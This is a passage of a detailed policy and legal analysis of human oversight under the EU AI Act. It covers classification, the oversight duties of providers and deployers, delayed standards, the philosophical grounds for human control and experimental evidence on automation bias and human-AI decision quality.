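Intended purpose is especially difficult to describe for general-purpose products. Under paragraph 12, if a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of its intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable given what the system can do. Excluding hiring or similar uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. A system's capability can therefore affect its classification, even though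 the official test is purpose. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) called this effectively a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and thought it might set a high bar for providers that mention recruitment among many other uses.

BSA, a lobby group for business software companies, objected in its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) that the draft would in effect abolish the category of general-purpose AI systems. It wanted contracts and acceptable-use policies to count, and argued that a customer who uses a general tool for a high-risk purpose should be responsible for the result. The Commission already accepts part of this argument, since an employer that changes the purpose of a non-high-risk system to hiring may take on the provider's duties. BSA and the Commission disagree about whether marketing a system for general use already covers hiring.

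BSA has a point about the Act's wording, which defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies and treats foreseeable misuse separately. But a company that advertises its assistant for "any office task" has arguably specified hiring too. Safeguards in the product would be better evidence of intended purpose than a contract. EPD notes that the draft places a chatbot that clearly refuses to give voting advice outside the entry on elections. The provider of an assistant that refused to rank job applicants could make a similar case, though EPD also asked the Commission to specify which safeguards are sufficient.

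### Tools that people control well

Classifying systems by purpose can also burden tools that people use carefully. Suppose a charity receives 12 applications, and two staff members read and discuss them all before looking at the software's ranking. The ranking may make very little difference, but the software is still high-risk. The law firm Osborne Clarke warned in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the Article 6(3) exemption could be narrower than many providers expect.

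The burden is easier to justify from the provider's side. A company sells the same ranker to the charity and to a retailer that gets thousands of applications a week, and it has to classify the product before it knows how either will use it. If the classification depended on careful use, the retailer's applicants would lose the protection. The charity does bear some of the burden, because deployers of high-risk systems also have duties.

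BSA proposed giving human review more weight under the product safety rules. It asked the Commission to confirm that a system is not a safety component if a person reviews its outputs and it cannot directly act on or control what it analyses. This test requires more than a person's sign-off, because the system must also be unable to act directly. But a person can only review the outputs they see, so if software for detecting overheating in a machine fails to raise an alarm, the engineer has nothing to review.

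The European Commission can add new conditions for exemption if there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that certain Annex III systems pose no significant risk, provided that the overall level of protection does not fall. Evidence that a particular kind of supervised tool is safe could therefore lead to a new exemption. That exemption would not cover the charity's ranker, because the Commission cannot use this power to change the rule on profiling. Software that scores applicants would leave the high-risk class only if the Commission used its separate power, which has its own conditions, to amend or remove uses in Annex III, or if EU legislators changed the Act.

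## What does the EU's human oversight duty require?

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the competence, training, authority and support to do it. Neither article specifies how many mistakes an overseer has to catch, and the European standard that should supply such detail was still unfinished in October 2026.

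### What the provider must make possible

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as it has stood since July 2026. Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, so even careful testing before sale cannot replace later oversight.

Paragraph 2 says oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both when the system is used for its intended purpose and when it is misused in ways the provider could reasonably foresee. Oversight matters most for risks that remain once the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy, so overseers are likely to have to catch faults that nobody noticed in testing.

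Under paragraph 3, the provider can build oversight measures into the system where this is technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the maker of a benefits-fraud score might add a screen that explains each score and tell the benefits office to have a second official check a sample of cases. Read literally, the phrase "either one or both" lets a provider rely on instructions alone, but paragraph 1 still requires a design that allows effective oversight.

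Paragraph 4 lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do.

| What overseers must be able to do | What it might mean in a benefits office |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults | The official knows that scores are unreliable for people with irregular earnings, and can see if scores suddenly rise |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Training and on-screen warnings remind the official not to trust the score too readily |
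| Interpret the output correctly | The official knows that a score of 80 does not mean an 80% chance of fraud |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The official can keep paying a claimant who has a high score |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Somebody can switch the software off, and payments continue while it is off |

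The provider only has to enable overseers to do these things, "as appropriate and proportionate", and does not have to ensure that they do. The second item is especially modest because it requires only awareness of automation bias, and an official who is aware of the bias could still sign every recommendation.

A system's safe state depends on how it is used. A benefits office can switch off its software and keep paying people, but a patient might be in danger if an insulin pump stopped.

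According to *Recital 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers should also, where appropriate, build in limits that the system cannot override and make sure it responds to its human operator. Overseers should get guidance on whether, when and how to intervene. Built-in limits would be valuable because they work even when nobody is monitoring the system.

### Two people for a biometric match

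Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. For example, a stadium might use face recognition to keep out banned fans, where other laws allow this. If the software matches a man at the gate with somebody on the list, the stewards cannot turn him away until two people have separately confirmed the match. This puts both checkers in the loop, whereas the rest of Article 14 requires only that people be able to step in.

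The rule may be less demanding in practice than it sounds. Under Recital 73, the two people may work for the same organisation, one of them may be the person operating the system, and it could be enough for the system to record their checks automatically in its logs. A second checker who can see that a colleague has already said yes may just agree, and the two verifications would then hardly be separate.

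The rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the second check may be missing where people need it most.

Article 26 keeps a weaker safeguard when police use AI to identify people from recorded images. They may not base a decision that harms someone's legal position solely on the system's output. One officer's confirmation might satisfy this rule.

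### What the deployer must do

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers may decide how to organise their own staff and resources to carry out the provider's oversight measures.

Ofqual's advisory group had no such authority, and a benefits official who needs a manager's permission to reject a recommendation arguably lacks it too. "Support" could include enough time to read the files, but Article 26 sets no maximum caseload.

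Dividing the work this way lets each side rely on the other. A provider might write that a trained official should review every case, knowing that many offices are short of staff. The office might assume the software is safe because it came with oversight features. Evidence from deployers may not reveal the problem, because teams often point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*. Such a chart shows who is responsible, but not whether that person has the time or power to disagree with the software's output.

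Deployers also have duties that go beyond individual decisions. They must monitor the system and keep any logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend its use. Someone who examines six months of logs could notice that the software gives high scores to nearly everyone in one neighbourhood, which an official who sees one claimant's file at a time might never spot.

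The amendment of July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, did not change these oversight duties. The Commission's consolidated text marks no changes in Article 14, and Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that overseers must still be trained. But legislators weakened a broader duty on training. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy, and now they have to take measures to support its development. The European Union justified this change by citing the burden on companies, particularly smaller ones.

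### What the text leaves open

Article 14 does not define "effectively" or indicate whether an overseer who catches half of a system's serious mistakes is effective enough. Cornelia Kutterer, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, suggests taking cues from EU data protection law, which requires a "meaningful" level of human involvement in automated decisions. That standard helps rule out overseers approving decisions automatically, but it does not specify how effective their oversight must be either.

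Article 14 is just as vague about autonomy. It requires oversight to match a system's risks, autonomy and context of use, but it contains no scale of autonomy and no measures for each level. Suppose a bank uses a credit-scoring tool that rejects applicants by itself. The bank could have staff review a sample of rejections each week, set the tool to refer borderline cases to a person, or make it stop automatically when rejections rise sharply. It could also require a clerk to approve each rejection, though this would reduce the tool's autonomy rather than match it with stronger oversight. All four options seem compatible with the wording.

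It is also unclear whether a provider may sell a high-risk system that nobody could oversee. On a strict reading it may not, because paragraph 1 requires effective oversight without exception. The words "when technically feasible" in paragraph 3 apply only to measures the provider builds in, so they do not excuse a provider from ensuring oversight. On a more lenient reading, the words "as appropriate and proportionate" in paragraph 4 mean that a provider has to offer only as much oversight as the technology permits.

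An implanted heart device with AI software might have to give a shock within seconds, too quickly for a doctor to approve or stop it. Banning the device would lead to deaths if it worked well. Doctors could still review its records afterwards and reprogram it, and the maker could limit the number of shocks. This arguably counts as effective oversight, since paragraph 1 requires people to oversee the system while it is in use, not to intervene in every action. The strict reading is more convincing for a system whose mistakes nobody could detect even later, because an overseer would have nothing to act on.

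The European Commission intends to publish further guidance on the requirements for high-risk systems, according to its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026). That guidance could settle some of these questions.

### Checklists and experiments

Even with a clearer definition, an auditor would need a way to check whether a particular oversight arrangement works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes methods ranging from checklists to experiments.

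A checklist turns Article 14 into items that an auditor can tick, such as whether there is a stop button or whether the overseer has been told about automation bias. Checklists are cheap and familiar from other product rules. But an office can satisfy every item even if its officials approve everything the system recommends. Adding items helps only up to a point, because there are countless details the list could cover, such as each overseer's skills and the length of a shift.

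In an experiment, overseers would monitor the system for a set time while researchers recorded whether they noticed faulty outputs, intervened when necessary and corrected the decisions that needed correcting. Researchers could also compare several designs, such as different ways of explaining a score. An experiment measures the effectiveness of oversight directly, but it requires money and specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction. The results may not carry over to another workplace, and it is unclear whether a company would have to repeat the study after each software update or change of staff.

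The results would also need interpreting. Suppose the benefits software makes 200 recommendations, and the testers know that 20 are wrong. The official corrects 12 of those but also overturns 30 that were right, which raises the number of mistakes from 20 to 38. The office might still prefer this if the 12 corrections kept families from losing their rent money and the 30 new mistakes only delayed some fraud inquiries. Article 14 contains no guidance on how to weigh one kind of mistake against the other.

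This example assumes that the testers know the right answers, but Langer and colleagues point out that often nobody does. Fairness has several definitions that a system cannot satisfy all at once, so two auditors could disagree about whether an overseer should have rejected a ranking of job applicants. It is also hard to measure whether someone understands a system's limits. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant", and a company could justify whatever it did as the best possible option. The same uncertainty could discourage small businesses from using AI, because they cannot afford a compliance department.

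The authors suggest combining the methods, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. That would save money, but it would miss an office that easily passes the checklist because it has a stop button and a training certificate, even though its officials never disagree with the software. Logs might be a better way to decide when to run an experiment. If they show that officials accepted all of the last 5,000 recommendations, an auditor has a reason to investigate, although the software might just be very accurate.

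### Spain's practical guide

Spain's AI supervisory agency has tried to turn Article 14 into measures that companies can build or carry out. Its guide (AESIA, 2025) came out of a pilot in which companies and authorities worked on compliance together. The guide isn't binding, and AESIA planned to update it after the Digital Omnibus. It uses two invented systems as examples, one that proposes how much aid a family should receive and one that proposes doses for an insulin pump.

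The most original measure is a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether people notice. The pump's software might propose an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor would have to spot the problem, mark it as an error and enter the right dose. The provider builds this mode, and the deployer uses it before launch and in training. It must not be used on real cases, because the deliberate errors could lead to real mistakes.

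This test is a small version of the experiments Langer and colleagues describe, and it is much cheaper because it comes with the product. It can show that a doctor is able to catch a bad dose, but it is weaker evidence that the same doctor would catch one on an ordinary working day, when they are tired and not expecting a test.

Officials who grant aid should also see, in plain language, how accurate the predictions have been and whether similar families get similar results. Families should be able to learn why the office refused them and what would have changed the decision. Both provider and deployer need a governance plan that covers risk management, procedures and training, including a check that people have learned what they were taught. The system should record both its proposal and the person's final decision, which would make it easy to calculate how often the two differ.

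Outside biometric identification, Article 14 does not require anyone to approve each output. AESIA goes further and usually recommends that a person validate each action of a high-risk system, even when there are many. It is wary of letting systems act first and having people check later, because harm to someone's rights may be hard to undo.

AESIA's advice suits the aid system, where decisions can wait and a mistake is serious. It would not work for a pump that adjusted the dose every few minutes. AESIA accepts that there are often too many actions for a human to intervene in each one. Approving everything may also leave reviewers less time for each case. Whatever the arrangement, AESIA wants a way to deactivate the system immediately and a plan to keep the service running.

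### A late standard and later deadlines

National guides like Spain's are meant to help until harmonised European standards exist. If a high-risk system conforms to such a standard, authorities presume that it meets the corresponding requirements of the Act. The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for these standards in May 2023. They missed the first deadline of April 2025 and an extended one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's research service. By late October 2026, only one standard had appeared, on quality management.

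Human oversight was at first part of a broader draft standard that also covered logging and transparency. It now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). DIN, the German standards body, published it in August 2026 and opened it for public comment until 7 October. Its table of contents covers several of the gaps in Article 14. It groups oversight measures into reviewing outputs afterwards, intervening after an alert, and monitoring continuously. Other clauses cover how quickly an overseer must react, overload, and how much risk a provider may leave for deployers to handle. Testing for automation bias has its own clause, separate from awareness of it. For biometric identification, the draft covers the independence of the reviewers.

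One clause deals with the "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", which suggests that the drafters expect providers to sell some systems that nobody can stop in time, probably with other safeguards.

According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the standard is intended mainly for organisations that put systems on the market or into service. It may therefore be less help in deciding how many files a deployer can reasonably give each official. An international guide, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), is also in draft, but only a harmonised European standard gives providers the presumption that they comply.

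The delay to the standards was one reason for the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The new date for high-risk AI in products under EU safety laws is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems already on the market may benefit from a separate grace period. If the oversight standard is late again, providers will still have to comply from these dates and show in some other way that their oversight is effective.

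## What is human control meant to protect?

Under the AI Act, human oversight is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. That aim does not explain why a person should do the job instead of, for example, a second computer program. Supporters of human control give several reasons, which support different legal duties. They say that people catch errors, that somebody has to be answerable, and that a person facing a serious decision deserves a human hearing. They also argue that human control keeps public power legitimate and makes it possible to correct a system that pursues the wrong goal.

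### Whose autonomy?

In *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), the Commission's expert group based oversight on "respect for human autonomy". The group meant personal autonomy, and wrote that people who deal with AI should keep "full and effective self-determination". *Human oversight of AI systems*, an article in the legal newsletter In Principle, traces the AI Act's oversight duty to this principle. Recital 27 of the Act repeats the idea.

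The binding text is narrower, and *Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) points out that the Act never states that personal autonomy is an aim of oversight. If a system were accurate and harmless, reducing risk would be little reason to keep a person involved, but protecting personal autonomy might still be one.

It is also unclear whose personal autonomy matters. According to a passage quoted in PANELFIT's *Human agency and oversight*, the expert group wanted AI to support "the user's agency". In a benefits office, the user is the official, not the family whose payments depend on the fraud score.

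Two groups of advisers to the Commission called for the protection of human agency in a joint statement on 16 November 2026. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) discusses the statement and asks what human control is meant to protect. In its invented example, a housing clerk has 40 minutes to check a ranked list of 200 applicants, or 12 seconds each. The clerk can move any name but cannot see what the ranking left out, and the applicants cannot speak to the clerk.

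### Catching errors

The most practical argument is that software makes mistakes that a person may notice. Corrêa and colleagues give the example of police officers who review an AI analysis of airline passenger records before deciding whether to investigate a traveller. One reason for the review is the hope that officers will counteract the software's bias.

This is an empirical claim, and automation bias or a lack of time or knowledge can make it false. Corrêa and colleagues accept these objections but still prefer the extra safeguard, at least from a regulator's point of view. Green (2021) is more sceptical in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*.

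Even if the claim is true, it supports a second check, not necessarily a human one. Corrêa and colleagues themselves prefer automated oversight where the amount of data and the accuracy needed go far beyond human ability, as in monitoring an electricity network. A law based only on this argument should require evidence that the check finds mistakes, and should accept a program that finds more of them than a person does.

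### Keeping someone answerable

Software cannot compensate a victim, and penalties do not deter it. If a doctor must confirm an AI diagnosis, someone is answerable when it is wrong. Without such a person, there may be a responsibility gap, which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

Compensation alone does not require an overseer. The European Parliament's 2020 draft would have made operators of high-risk systems pay for harm even when they were not at fault, whether or not anyone was overseeing the system. The argument for human control is stronger when it rests on moral responsibility, because it seems unfair to blame people for something they could not control.

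In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out what meaningful human control would have to involve. The term comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, but they also apply it to self-driving cars and other civilian systems. They start from a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. The first condition can fail when a severe phobia stops someone from acting on reasons they accept. Someone who has been brainwashed may respond to reasons but not meet the second condition, because the reasons are another person's.

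Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process by which people act. To be under meaningful human control, a system must meet two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of people and to the relevant facts. It must also do so if those reasons or facts change, so a good record is not enough. In one of their examples, software learns to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It gets them right only because most of the wolves were standing in snow, so it would call a husky in the snow a wolf. A fraud score could have the same fault. If most past fraudsters had moved house often, the software might give high scores to anyone who moves often, including a woman escaping a violent partner. It would then be tracking changes of address instead of the deception the office wants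 to find.

Tracing requires the system's behaviour to lead back to at least one person involved in its design or use. That same person must be able to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, and also that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. If the programmers know that the fraud score is unreliable but think its use is the benefits office's responsibility, while the officials accept responsibility but overestimate the score, nobody meets both requirements.

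On this account, a person in the loop may have no meaningful control, for instance if they only press a button whenever a light comes on. A highly autonomous system can be under meaningful control if it reliably follows the reasons of its designers or of legislators. Changing a system's surroundings can also help keep it under control. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists, for example, might remain under control if it has a separate lane. A grower who understands the greenhouse controller and accepts responsibility for it could have meaningful control without approving any of its actions.

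The account has limits as a legal test. It does not guarantee good behaviour, because a system under human control can still serve a bad purpose. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack is in control of it. They also leave open whose reasons are relevant. A claimant and a finance minister may disagree about whether stopping a rightful payment is worse than missing a fraud, and an auditor cannot settle that by inspecting the software. Veluwenkamp thinks the framework also contains an ambiguity that needs resolving. Still, tracing gives legislators a fairly definite requirement to impose, that a named person understands the system and knows that they are answerable for it.

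### The moral crumple zone

Naming a responsible person can also produce a scapegoat. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame an operator who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the aircraft handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. The angle became so steep that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. American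 headlines focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this plane.

Elish doesn't deny that the pilots made mistakes, but objects that the rules left almost nobody else to blame. Under the certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, even though people are bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency. US regulations also make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft.

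A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 followed a similar pattern. A self-driving Uber test car failed to recognise a pedestrian, and Uber's software had disabled the manufacturer's automatic braking. Soon afterwards, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault, but he did not rule out charges against the safety driver, who had been looking down.

Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The technicians could not have known, and investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault by the time the press reported the accidents. Elish also examines public blame, mainly in the United States, rather than how courts assign liability. The cases therefore show that a human operator can draw attention away from a faulty design, but not how often this happens.

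The tracing condition offers a partial answer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that if operators fail through no fault of their own, the people who designed or maintained the system may be responsible. A benefits official who signs dozens of files a day without knowing how the score works would not meet the condition, so the official's signature should not settle who is responsible. A law that requires a named person would therefore also have to give that person information, time and the power to refuse, and keep the provider responsible for the design.

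### A right to a human decision

Another argument for human control is that, as a matter of dignity, people who may lose a job or a home deserve a hearing from someone who can understand their situation. Corrêa and colleagues describe a teacher who talks to a struggling pupil, learns that the pupil looks after siblings at home, and allows more time for assignments. A fixed standard would have penalised the pupil. EU data protection law already gives people a limited right not to be subject to fully automated decisions.

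The legal scholar Aziz Huq looked for a general justification for such a right and did not find one. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) begins with a case that seems to support it. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, and she could not get federal housing assistance until a conscientious employee investigated and found the mistake.

Huq's main objection is that reviewers also reverse correct decisions. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, an essay for general readers, gives the example of wealthy parents who appeal against low grades their children deserved. If the reviewers give in, the number of wrong grades rises. Reverting to human judgment can also do harm. Flint, Michigan, had a very effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city went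 back to human judgment in 2018 and found defective pipes at a far lower rate.

Huq also does not accept that a human decision is always more dignified. A rushed official may dislike a claimant or make them feel ashamed, while a machine is at least impersonal. Many benefits rules depend on a fixed list of facts, so hearing a claimant's other reasons would not change even a sympathetic official's decision.

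Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. Huq uses the term to mean that the tool should avoid flawed training data, meet the usual standards of its industry, and respect due process, privacy and equality. This is broader than the statistical meaning, under which a risk score is well calibrated if, for example, 30 out of every 100 people with a 30% score have the predicted outcome. Audits of the whole system would matter more than reviews of single cases. The proposal covers only decisions by the state, and it excludes those that require moral judgment or have no suitable outcome to predict. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* supports Huq's proposal and recasts it as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

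In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2024) dispute the general premise that human decisions are so flawed that machines will improve on them. They argue that judging people involves moral and emotional considerations that algorithms cannot yet handle and perhaps never will. Relying on quantifiable data may also change the decision itself. For example, an official might consider whether a family is being dishonest, while software measures how closely the family resembles past fraudsters.

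This is partly consistent with Huq's view, since Huq also excludes moral judgments. The two views could still differ on which decisions are moral. Estimating the likelihood of fraud is a prediction, but stopping a family's rent money before anyone has proved fraud is arguably a moral choice. Solove and Matsumi also say that people often review algorithmic output badly, so their argument supports having a person make the decision from the start more than it supports adding a reviewer at the end.

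Another problem with Huq's proposal is that even good systems make mistakes. Suppose a score of 80 meant an 80% chance of fraud. Out of 100 claimants with that score, about 20 would be innocent, and a right to a well-calibrated system would not restore their payments. Huq replies that every procedure produces some errors and that even criminal courts tolerate some wrongful convictions. But criminal courts also hear appeals. If wealthy people appeal more often, the office could make appeals easier for everyone else.

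A right to contest a decision need not include a right to have a human make it. Taylor needed a way to get the false flag removed, after which software could have decided the claim correctly. A person would be essential only if the claimant raised a point that the software could not take into account. Combining individual appeals with well-tested machines seems better than choosing between them, because appeals can also reveal faults that an audit has missed.

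### Public power and wrong goals

Some critics are more concerned about the government's power than about any one decision. Langford reports in *Taming the Digital Leviathan* that optimists expect automated public decisions to be more predictable and efficient, while critics fear new forms of social control, arbitrariness and inequality. For example, setting the threshold in a fraud score is a political choice about how many innocent families to put at risk to catch one more fraudster, and a contractor's engineers may end up making it.

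An official's signature on each case doesn't solve this problem, because the official did not choose the threshold. It would help more if an elected or publicly accountable body approved the threshold, published it and had to defend it in court. Requiring a human decision might still restrain the state by making its power harder to use. Huq acknowledges this but points out that whether this friction is desirable depends on the activity. Slowing fraud investigations might protect families, but slowing payments would hurt them.

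A system can also do exactly what its designers specified when the specification is wrong. Suppose the office tells its software to maximise the money it recovers, and the software learns to target small overpayments to people who rarely appeal. Each case might look correct to the official who checks it. Huq notes that designers have to specify the goal of this kind of software fully, whereas human decisions leave room for the law's aims to develop. But he adds that the power to correct a system could lie elsewhere in the institution, so this is no reason to have a person decide every case.

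This argument supports a power to stop the system and change its goal. Somebody would have to look at the overall pattern to notice the problem, and stopping would have to be practical. An office that has dismissed all its investigators may be unable to switch the system off because nobody is left to do the work. The Commission's advisers made a related point in November 2026, calling for stronger testing, oversight and safeguards for uses of AI that are difficult to reverse.

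### Different duties under one name

"Human oversight" can refer to any of these duties, and most of them do not require a person to decide every case.

| Reason for human control | What the law would require | Must a person decide every case? |
|---|---|---|
| Catching errors | A second check that demonstrably finds mistakes | No, if sampling or another program works better |
| Keeping someone answerable | A named person with understanding and authority | No |
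| Dignity of the person judged | A right to a hearing and to contest the result | Usually only on request, but always if machine judgment is wrong in itself |
| Legitimate public power | Public approval of the rules and a way to challenge them | No |
| Correcting wrong goals | A power to stop and change the system | No |

If a benefits office's only form of oversight were a manager with an off switch, the manager could stop a system with a bad goal, but a claimant in Taylor's position would still have nobody to ask about being wrongly flagged. If the office instead had an official sign every suspension, each file would have a name on it, but perhaps nobody would have the power to change the threshold.

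Article 14 comes closest to requiring a second check and a power to stop the system, and Article 26 also requires overseers to have competence and authority. Neither article gives the claimant a way to contest a score. A provider could therefore meet its oversight duty and still leave a claimant without a hearing, unless another law grants one.

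## Can people exercise the control that the law expects of them?

People often cannot exercise this control reliably. In many experiments, they accept a system's wrong outputs or reject its correct ones, even when they are experienced professionals who are free to disagree. Some ways of sharing the work between people and AI systems do succeed, and comparing them with the failures suggests what a law should require.

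### Green's case against oversight policies

Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, 23 of which were laws or proposed laws. Green uses "oversight" to mean a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result, such as a judge deciding whether to follow a risk score. Some of the policies restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, while others require that officials remain free to depart from a machine's advice, or call for "meaningful" oversight without defining it. Green argues that these policies assume people can oversee algorithms, while the vast majority of the research suggests that they can't do so reliably.

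Police officers tend to trust algorithms too much. Officers in London who used live facial recognition thought the computer's matches were correct about three times as often as they were. In Detroit, police arrested a man solely because of a match that was clearly wrong. American judges override algorithmic advice more readily, but often make worse decisions when they do. They frequently reject recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

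The usual remedies have not worked well either. Explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust the output more even when it is wrong, and automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to check the output.

Green's second criticism is that requiring human oversight makes flawed systems look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges could consult COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, as long as they kept their own discretion over the sentence. It upheld the defendant's sentence in that case because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that consulting a score is pointless if it is never allowed to change a sentence. If it is allowed to, he thinks the court should have asked whether COMPAS was accurate and fair enough for that use, and that the judge's discretion gave the court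 a reason not to ask. He also argues that if officials constantly have to correct an algorithm, the government should improve it or stop using it.

Some of the evidence is positive. Green cites a study of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors. Green argues against assuming that oversight works, but does not want governments to hand decisions over to machines, and the argument does not rule out showing that a particular arrangement works.

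### An experiment on discriminatory advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to test whether they would correct discriminatory AI recommendations (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants". The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for doing a job, and played a game in which they chose how much borrowed money to repay. The researchers then trained software to predict how well each applicant would do. A "generic" version used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score, while a "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

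Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times. About a third worked without software, a third saw the fair version's recommendations and a third saw the generic version's. The researchers told the last group that relying on the software might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how much each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade.

The professionals followed the generic version, which gave better grades to men and Germans, as readily as the fair one. Those who worked alone favoured women and Germans. The fair version removed the bias against men but did not reduce the bias by nationality. With the generic version, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians. Their oversight did not prevent this, even though they knew about the problem and could reject any recommendation.

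Participants often went against the recommendations. Even when one applicant had a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore interpret this as algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust or ignore a machine's advice, rather than the automation bias one might have expected. But recommendations that people follow only slightly more often than chance can still skew the results if they are always biased in the same direction.

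The set-up was artificial, and participants did not find out whether they had chosen well. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant performed. Most of them would have earned significantly more by following either version every time, so nobody had a financial reason to correct discrimination. This makes the experiment a weaker test of what people can do, but it may also make it more realistic, because employers reward recruiters for good hires. In follow-up sessions, 13 participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted feedback on their results and better guidance on when to override the software.

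### Are two judgments better than one?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of more than 100 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The gap was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), but it counts against any hope legislators might have that a person and a machine together will do better than either would alone.

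Although the average doesn't show it, combining people with AI improved the results on tasks where people were better than the AI, while adding a person made the results worse on tasks where the AI was better.

The gap persists in more recent studies. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) is a self-updating review of the same question, in which AI agents look for new experiments and extract their results. Its October 2026 estimate of the gap was 0.35 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.52. This interval overlaps the earlier one, so the estimates do not establish that the combinations have become worse.

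Oversight may still be useful despite these figures. The comparison is demanding, since a person and an AI together can do worse than the AI alone and still do better than the person alone. Average accuracy is also not the only relevant measure for a law on serious harm, because some mistakes do far more damage than others.

Still, the pattern is awkward for a law that relies on overseers. Organisations often buy a system because it does a task better than their staff, and on such tasks a person's contribution tends to lower accuracy. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) points out the irony that the people whose imperfections a system is supposed to overcome end up supervising it.

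### Doctors and wrong advice

To see whether overseers catch errors, researchers have to look separately at the cases where the system is wrong, as several medical experiments do. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

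| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

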